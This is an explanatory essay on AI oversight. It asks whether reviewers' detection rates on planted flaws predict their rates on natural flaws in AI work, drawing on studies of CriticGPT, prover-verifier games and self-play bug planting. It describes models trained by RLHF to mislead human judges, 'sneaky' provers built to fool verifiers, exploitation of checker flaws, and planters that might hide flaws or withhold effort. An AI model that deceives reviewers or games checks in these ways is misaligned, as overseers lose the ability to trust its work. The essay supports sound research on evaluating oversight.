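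This is encouraging evidence that catch rates for individual types can carry over from planted to natural faults, but it comes from one grader and nine runs. The search also covered only runs the grader had approved, so it could not measure how often the grader catches natural faults of other types.

### Traces of editing

Two flaws of the same type can still differ in how hard they are to find. One reason is that researchers filter out easy flaws or keep ones that fool a critic. Another is that editing can leave traces, such as a change in style, that draw attention to the altered passage even if the overseer doesn't understand what is wrong with it.

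The planted contradictions in *Beyond Imitation* give some idea of how common such traces are. People who rated 50 of them judged that 34 percent did not flow smoothly from one sentence to the next, but that only 8 percent sounded obviously AI-generated. Some are also implausible because they say things few authors would say about their own work. In a paper that presented a way to defend an image-recognition model without any training, the altered text says that the method requires extensive training and offers nothing new.

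The researchers argue that such awkwardness should make planted flaws easier to catch. That is plausible, but the ratings don't show how much easier. Comparing detection rates for the awkward and smooth contradictions could test this, provided the two groups were similar in type and importance.

McAleese and colleagues looked for traces differently, by training classifiers to tell whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. Half of the examples had been tampered with, so guessing would be right half the time. Small models did poorly, which suggests that the editing left no obvious marks, but larger models did better.

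A large model may succeed at this task by recognising the bugs themselves, so its success does not prove that there were traces. In the tenth of cases where the researchers' largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught about 54 percent of the bugs, so the critics were not relying only on the clues the classifier used. Using harmless edits by the same planter as controls would be a more direct check.

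Language models can leave obvious traces when asked to make a mistake. In early experiments reported in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025), the models often admitted in the text that they were making a mistake, or made one that looked unnatural.

### How well the flaw fits its surroundings

A planted flaw can clash with the work around it even if the editing left no traces. When someone plants a flaw in a sound argument, the rest of the argument usually still supports the correct answer. In the bus-lane example, the altered step 7 still reports the neighbouring town's 5 percent improvement, which can reveal the flaw.

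An AI that made the same mistake naturally might never have thought to look at a neighbouring town. Its argument would also credit the lane with the full 20 points, but without the planted version's evidence against that conclusion.

Mahmud suggests a similar explanation for the hardware results. A mutant has one visible symbol changed in an otherwise correct module, while a model writes a buggy module as a whole, and the result looks right. This is plausible, but the experiment did not test it separately from the mix of bug types.

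Planted flaws can resemble natural ones more closely if they arise by accident. *SWE-at-Scale* compares bugs that a model added on request with bugs that a model introduced by accident while rewriting code. Human judges preferred the accidental bugs by a substantial margin. The researchers note that rewriting is closer to how programmers introduce bugs by accident. But judgements about realism don't show how often an overseer would catch each kind of bug, and a realistic bug could still be easy to find.

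An experiment could separate fit from the other causes by comparing two versions of a document with the same flaw in the same place. The first would be the original, with its natural flaw. To make the second, the planter would correct the flaw throughout the document and then put back only the central mistake. If overseers caught the mistake more often in the second version, and harmless edits drew no extra objections, the likely reason would be the correct material around it.

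### When the errors match but the detection rates don't

Experiments by Wu and colleagues suggest that studying an AI's natural errors and planting errors with the same distribution may not be enough to solve all of these problems. The researchers were trying to teach small language models to notice and correct their own mistakes in multiplication problems and 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles.

They looked at the mistakes the models made, such as forgetting to carry a digit, and wrote a program that made similar ones. They inserted these mistakes into correct worked solutions, and after each one they added an acknowledgment of the error and the correct step. They trained the models on a mixture of these solutions and fully correct ones.

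To check whether the planted errors matched natural ones on multiplication, they collected 100 worked solutions in which each model had made a mistake. For each solution, the program generated 10,000 possible errors at the point where the model had gone wrong. The model's exact mistake was among them for 95 to 99 percent of the solutions, depending on the model.

The training worked much better on planted errors than on natural ones. A version of Google's Gemma 3 with about a billion parameters recognised 83 percent of planted multiplication errors and 20 percent of natural ones. A version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters recognised 100 percent and 78 percent. On Sudoku, the Qwen model recognised 94 percent of planted errors and 8 percent of natural ones. The researchers had measured how closely planted errors resembled natural ones only for multiplication, so a weaker resemblance in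 Sudoku could explain part of that gap.

Producing a natural error at least once is also a weaker match than producing it as often as it naturally occurs. The program gave the exact mistake a probability of more than 15 percent for about 70 percent of Qwen's mistakes and about 30 percent of Gemma's. Qwen also recognised more of its natural errors than Gemma did, as would be expected if closer matching helps, but two models are too few to show this.

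Wu and colleagues think the main problem is context. Their program put mistakes at random places in the calculation. A model makes its own mistakes where it rates the wrong answer as most likely, so it has difficulty noticing them. Qwen sometimes wrote that it had made a multiplication mistake and then repeated the same wrong step.

A separate overseer may not have this difficulty, because it did not produce the error, but an overseer built on the same model as the author, or a similar one, is more likely to have it. The experiment also measured what small models learned from training, not how well a capable reviewer catches errors without that training. But it shows that two sets containing the same errors can give very different detection rates. To match natural flaws, a planter may need to choose mistakes the author would make and put them where the author would make them.

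Training on planted flaws can widen the gap between the two catch rates. Most of CriticGPT's training examples contained bugs that people had inserted, and its advantage over ChatGPT was larger on planted bugs than on natural ones. McAleese and colleagues found that it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs, perhaps partly because it had come to report fewer problems in general.

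The training carried over to natural bugs to some extent. CriticGPT reviewed them more completely, and with fewer false complaints, than a version of ChatGPT that had received a similar amount of training on ordinary data. But anyone who trains and tests an overseer on planted flaws from the same source is likely to overestimate how well it will do on natural ones.

### Designing a fair comparison

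A fair comparison would start with work that AI systems have produced, on tasks where researchers can identify flaws without relying on a reviewer. For programs, they could run a large hidden set of tests. For data analyses, a separate team could redo the work from the raw data. The researchers would include every flaw found this way, even if all the overseers missed it.

As in the coupling experiment proposed earlier, they would then plant flaws in corrected versions of the same documents. This would hold subject, length and style constant, which the comparison with withdrawn papers could not do.

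In *Tricky²*, Granger, Khati and colleagues (2026) built much of what is needed to compare how often planted and natural flaws are caught in programs. They started with 3,043 faulty programs people had submitted to programming contests, along with corrected versions of some of them. They had GPT-5 and a smaller OpenAI model add one bug at a time from a list of five types, such as errors in loops or in conditions. The human bugs and the added ones occur in programs for the same tasks, with the same tests.

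Humans wrote the natural bugs in the collection, so it can't yet test whether planted flaws represent the ones an AI makes naturally. Granger and colleagues say that collecting natural AI bugs at scale is infeasible, since records rarely show which code an AI wrote and many companies keep their code private. They checked the altered programs only for syntax and compilation errors, so some of the planted bugs may be harmless. Running the shared tests would catch many of the harmless ones.

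Some of their programs contain both a human bug and a planted one. In a small trial of 135 programs, a model repaired these less often than programs with a single bug. One bug may hide or complicate another, so a comparison of detection rates is easier to interpret if each version contains only one known flaw.

The researchers should classify every flaw, natural or planted, under the same categories before the review begins. Someone not involved in the scoring should describe both kinds in the same format and level of detail. Otherwise the scorer will have a precise record of each planted flaw and perhaps only a vague note about the natural one, as happened with Lemma 9.

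A researcher needs about 290 natural flaws and 290 planted ones to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between catch rates of 80 and 70 percent, if the results are independent. Testing for that difference separately in five types of flaw would take about 1,450 natural flaws and 1,450 planted ones in total. With fewer, the researcher might find no significant difference for any type even if overseers catch natural flaws much less often than planted ones.

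## Flaws shaped by training or beyond the planter's own ability

Even a fair comparison of planted and natural flaws applies only to the AI systems that produced the work. Later systems may make mistakes that are harder to catch, because developers train them partly on what reviewers approve. This training removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Once AI work goes beyond what human experts can follow, people may be unable to plant flaws like the ones that matter most.

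### What training on approval leaves behind

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) make the first argument in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, which is about AI systems that do alignment research. This research tries to make AI behave as its developers intend, and much of it depends on judgements that people tend to get wrong, such as how far a result from a small experiment applies to a more powerful system. If developers train an AI on people's ratings of such research, they reward the AI for work that looks right, so the errors that remain will mostly be ones that people don't spot.

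Suppose an AI makes 60 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones, reviewers catch 90 percent of the obvious errors and 10 percent of the subtle ones, and training removes the same share of each.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous errors | 60 | 6 |
| Subtle errors | 40 | 36 |
| Errors the reviewers catch | 58 | 9 |
| Errors they miss | 42 | 33 |
| Detection rate | 58% | 21% |

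The reviewers are as good as before, and would still catch 58 percent of a planted set that copied the old mix of errors. The work has also improved, since fewer errors get past them. But someone who relied on the old rate would estimate from the 9 catches that there were about 16 errors, when there were 42. Training could also make the AI's errors more convincing, which could increase the number missed.

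Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make some errors that people wouldn't. For example, an AI might write a test of whether another model is scheming and name the file `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal the test's purpose to that model. A reviewer may not think to check for this, but unfamiliar errors aren't always hard to see, and this one is obvious to anyone who reads the file name. Bowkis and colleagues also mention a less visible version, in which a model works out who wrote a test from subtle clues in the text.

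Their paper is an argument, not a measurement, and they acknowledge that many current errors are fairly easy to catch.

### People approving more wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on two models that are tiny by current standards. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The researchers trained both by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn higher scores.

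The scores for the questions came from a model that imitated human ratings. The scores for the programs depended on passing two simple tests, because people in a pilot study mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. People then judged answers from before and after the training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program.

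| Task | Source of the training scores | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Ratings of answers to similar questions | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions | General preferences between chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | Two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

These figures cover only items that the model got wrong both before and after training. The share of correct answers barely changed. People spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

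Before training, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, it argued more consistently, and people found its invented evidence more convincing. The trained programming model wrote faulty programs that were harder to read and could pass every test a reviewer wrote.

When Wen and colleagues trained models on whether answers were correct, the models misled people far less often, so the flawed scores were a likely cause, rather than reinforcement learning in general. More capable models might have earned more of their scores by answering correctly, and reviewers with more time might have caught more of the errors.

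The same study shows how a test on deliberate flaws can mislead. Earlier researchers had built a detector that reads a model's internal activity, and it was almost perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model trained to write them whenever it saw a certain trigger. Wen and colleagues built an improved version, which worked on that model but did little better than chance on the team's own model. The two models differed in other ways, so the origin of the flaws may not fully explain the difference in results.

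### Newer measurements

AI reviewers, too, can find stronger models' errors harder to catch. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), 15 language models, all now old, judged one another's answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong mathematical solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17 percent of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the gap doesn't simply reflect differences in problem difficulty.

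Weaker models more often made surface errors, such as contradicting themselves, while stronger ones tended to make a mistake early and then reason consistently from it. A planted edit that is inconsistent with the rest of a document is therefore more like a weak model's error than a strong one's.

The judges also accepted slightly more of the stronger models' correct answers, so they may have become more willing to approve any well-argued answer. Zhou and colleagues compared models of different ability, so their results can't show how much of the difference came from training on approval.

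*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the automatic checkers that developers use to score models during training. In one study, an AI judge marked medical answers against a checklist, and the model earned credit for more items as training went on. The undeserved share of this new credit grew from 39 to 65 percent with a weak judge but showed no such trend with a strong one.

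The review also suggests that the argument has a limit, because a checker's mistakes do the most damage when the model can learn to trigger them reliably. In one experiment, a checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the model's final success rate was 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under an accurate checker. When a similar mistake occurred only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. In another study, faulty tests accepted some incorrect programs, but the amount of wrongly accepted work did not grow over 800 training steps. Reviewers who miss errors at random are therefore less of a problem than reviewers who all miss the same kind.

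Most published error rates for checkers come from a fixed set of answers, but a model's answers change during training. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a checker on the model's own answers at the start and end of training. Developers need to measure an overseer the same way if they use its verdicts to train the AI it reviews.

### Flaws the planter cannot write

Suppose the town in the bus-lane argument opened the lane just after its slowest month on record. Journeys would probably have got faster anyway, because an unusually bad month tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. Subtracting the neighbouring town's 5 percent doesn't correct for this if that town had no such month. A planter who understands this problem could create it by deleting a passage that compares the bad month with earlier ones, but one who had never heard of it couldn't plan such a flaw or notice it in the clean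 copy.

Human experts may be in this position with future AI work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that AI research could use new mathematics that people struggle to understand. It adds that researchers who do less of the work themselves could lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors. Bowkis and colleagues expect some arguments to rest on unfamiliar concepts or on patterns an AI has learned from vast amounts of data. People could still plant a wrong total or a contradiction in the parts they follow, but even thousands of these flaws would not measure how well an overseer checks the rest.

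The limit is less severe when software can confirm a flaw, because a fixed rule can then plant flaws in a program that nobody understands.

### Letting the strongest model write the flaws

A model that can do the work may be able to write flaws that people can't. But the mistakes it writes on request may differ from the ones it makes by accident. In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) asked an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 either to add a bug or to add a feature, and they kept the feature changes that accidentally broke an existing test. Three models, all since superseded, then tried to fix the bugs.

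| Model | Deliberate bugs fixed | Accidental bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 54.6% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5 | 67.8% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o | 13.4% | 18.5% |

The two stronger models had more trouble with the accidental bugs than with the deliberate ones. The deliberate bugs were also less varied, and most fell into two categories. Part of the difference in difficulty may come from size, because the accidental bugs involved changes to 4.2 files on average and the deliberate ones to 1.3. The experiment measured repair, and an overseer that can fix a bug when told about a failing test may still not notice it in a review.

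Asking a model to plant flaws works best if it can recognise its own mistakes. It may not be able to, since it makes many of them without detecting them. Collecting its accidental flaws avoids this problem, but something other than the model then has to identify them. If people can't follow the work, they can't identify accidental flaws or confirm that deliberate ones are really flaws.

When a model plants the flaws, the measured catch rate is reliable only if the model is not deliberately concealing flaws or withholding its best attempts.

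### Training a model to write convincing errors

Researchers can reward a model for producing flaws that get past a reviewer, instead of just asking it for flaws. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI did this with grade-school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They first trained a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then trained a larger model to play two roles, rewarding it for solutions that the verifier rated as convincing. These had to be correct in the "helpful" role and incorrect in the "sneaky" role. In each new round, they trained a verifier on solutions from the earlier rounds.

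Early sneaky solutions often contained several obvious mistakes, while later ones were mostly sound apart from a subtle error, such as turning a sentence into the wrong equation. People working under a time limit became worse at judging them, although the researchers warn that this result came from a pilot study with design flaws. Later verifiers were harder to fool, even for new sneaky models trained separately.

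This method needs problems with known answers, because otherwise the training can't reward a solution for being wrong. Researchers could train the planter on work they can grade and then use it on work they can't, but they would have to assume that its skill carries over and that the errors it plants there are real errors.

The planter's errors may also differ from natural ones. Training rewards the sneaky role for being wrong, while an ordinary author trained on approval can earn its reward by being right. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that the two roles developed distinct styles under another reward scheme they tried. A verifier could then recognise a sneaky solution by its style without finding the error.

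### Giving the overseer a handicap

Researchers can imitate a future gap in ability by weakening today's overseer. They might use a smaller model, allow less time, or ask non-experts to review work that experts can grade. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight methods on tasks that non-experts review and experts can grade, and on research problems solved after the model's training cutoff, which have answers that the model wasn't trained on.

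In the experiments by Kirchner and colleagues, training behaved similarly when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the larger model's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable. With equal power, later verifiers did not become harder to fool, possibly because the sneaky model could predict their mistakes too easily. The researchers couldn't rule out that poorly chosen settings caused either of these last two results. A planter that works well against one overseer may therefore be a poor test of another.

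Researchers may not be able to extrapolate from results at several handicaps. Zhou and colleagues found that on problems of medium difficulty, a judge's accuracy rose steadily with its own problem-solving ability. On hard mathematical problems, accuracy levelled off at about 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Anyone who extrapolated from the medium problems to harder ones would overestimate a stronger overseer's accuracy.

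A handicap also may not reproduce what a future overseer will lack. When a student misses a flaw that a professor understands, the professor can plant it and confirm that it is real, but nobody can plant or confirm a flaw that nobody understands.

Researchers could study this by limiting the planter's ability as well as the reviewer's. Students would plant flaws in professors' work, other students would review it, and professors would identify the natural flaws. If the reviewers caught 70 percent of the planted flaws and 30 percent of the natural ones, some of the 40-point gap might come from kinds of error that students don't know about. Planted and natural flaws differ in other ways too, so the researchers would need a set of flaws planted by professors for comparison.

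### Renewing the flaws as the overseer learns

A fixed set of planted flaws becomes easier as overseers improve, so some researchers train the planter and the overseer together. In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started with two copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. One learned to turn a correct step in a mathematical solution into a wrong one, and the other, the critic, learned to judge steps. The winner of each contest earned a reward.

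To check that a flaw was real, the researchers had a third model finish the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. They kept the flaw only if the model succeeded at least 75 percent of the time from the original step and never from the altered one. This rule needs no human reviewer, but it drops any flaw that the third model notices and corrects, so the remaining flaws are harder to catch.

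The critic's accuracy rose from 70.8 to 77.7 percent on ProcessBench, a separate collection of solutions whose errors people had marked. Training on planted flaws can therefore help a critic find errors that nobody planted.

Renewal works only while the planter keeps up with both the overseer and the AI whose work the overseer will review. In this study, the planter began weaker than the critic and fell further behind when both trained at the same pace. Chen and colleagues therefore matched the updated planter against the original critic. The planter also chose from five preset types of error, so renewal could produce new examples but not new types.

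*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes a way to produce bugs the planter didn't think of. One agent plants bugs and another tries to fix them. The failed fixes become new bugs, including mistakes the second agent made unintentionally. As with BugPilot, the method relies on tests to reveal the bugs.

Renewing the set of planted flaws makes scores hard to compare over time. If the detection rate falls from 70 to 60 percent on a new set, the overseer may have got worse or the new flaws may be harder to catch. Testing the old and new overseers on both sets would help to show which.

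### Why training on the planted set spoils the measure

An overseer that trains on planted flaws learns the planter's habits, such as the types of error it tends to plant, where it puts them and how it words them. The overseer's score on that planter's flaws can then rise much faster than its ability to catch other flaws.

Suppose an overseer catches 60 percent of planted flaws and 50 percent of natural ones. After training on planted flaws, it catches 95 percent of new flaws from the same planter and 55 percent of natural ones. A researcher who assumed that the natural rate was still five-sixths of the planted rate would estimate the natural rate at 79 percent. Testing on planted flaws that the overseer hasn't seen doesn't prevent this mistake, because the same planter's habits shape those flaws too.

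*On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022) describes bug-finding programs trained on planted bugs. They could score over 90 percent on test sets of planted bugs, but when they scanned real software, fewer than 10 percent of their warnings were correct. The paper attributes this gap to a mismatch between planted and real bugs.

However, rarity alone could cause a drop that large, because even a good detector's warnings can be mostly false alarms when bugs are rare. The low figure therefore doesn't show how many real bugs the detectors missed.

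In experiments by Wu and colleagues, a Qwen model trained on planted multiplication errors recognised and corrected 99 percent of planted errors but only 40 percent of natural ones. CriticGPT similarly learned to leave out error types that were rare in its planted training set.

Developers can spoil a planted set without training on it. If they try fifty prompts for the overseer and keep the one that scores highest, they are partly choosing the prompt that best suits that planter. A final test should use a different planter whose flaws played no part in training or choosing the overseer. Chen and colleagues could tell that their critic had improved because they tested it on errors from other sources.

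### Upper bounds, lower bounds and rankings

The overseer's catch rate on planted flaws is an upper bound on its catch rate on natural flaws if three conditions hold. The overseer must catch natural flaws of each type no more often than planted flaws of that type. Hard-to-catch types must make up at least as large a share of natural flaws as of planted ones. Any types missing from the planted set must be, on average, no easier to catch than the set as a whole. These conditions are plausible when the planted flaws are simple edits to sound work, especially if the AI author was trained on the approval of reviewers who resemble the overseer. They can fail if the author makes blatant mistakes, or if the overseer is good at spotting what those reviewers missed.

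The catch rate for planted flaws is a lower bound on the rate for natural flaws if natural flaws of each type are at least as easy to catch and the natural mix of types is no harder. This is plausible when the planter keeps only flaws that the overseer tends to miss and nothing has similarly selected the natural flaws. It becomes hard to defend once training on approval has selected for natural flaws that the overseer misses, or once the author can make errors that the planter cannot write.

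Either bound also requires accurate scoring and reviewing conditions similar to those of ordinary work. An overseer who searches harder because planted flaws are common may catch more flaws than they would in ordinary work, which would undermine a lower bound.

Errors beyond the planter's ability can make the natural rate very uncertain. Suppose they make up a share *u* of natural flaws, and the overseer catches all other natural flaws at the planted rate *d*. Because the overseer could catch none or all of the errors beyond the planter, the natural rate lies between

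(1 − *u*)*d* and (1 − *u*)*d* + *u*

If *d* is 80 percent and *u* is 30 percent, the natural rate could be anywhere from 56 to 86 percent. If nobody knows *u*, the natural rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent.

When neither bound holds, planted flaws may still rank two overseers correctly. The ranking is correct if the overseer who catches more planted flaws also catches more natural ones, even if each overseer's catch rates for planted and natural flaws differ by an unknown amount. A correct ranking is more plausible when the overseers work in similar ways and neither has trained on that planter's flaws.

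Flaws that the planter cannot write can also reverse the ranking of two overseers. Suppose Overseer A catches 85 percent of the kinds of flaw the planter can write and 10 percent of the other kinds, while Overseer B catches 80 percent and 40 percent, respectively. A scores higher on the planted flaws. But if 30 percent of natural flaws are of kinds the planter cannot write, A catches 62.5 percent of all natural flaws and B catches 68 percent.
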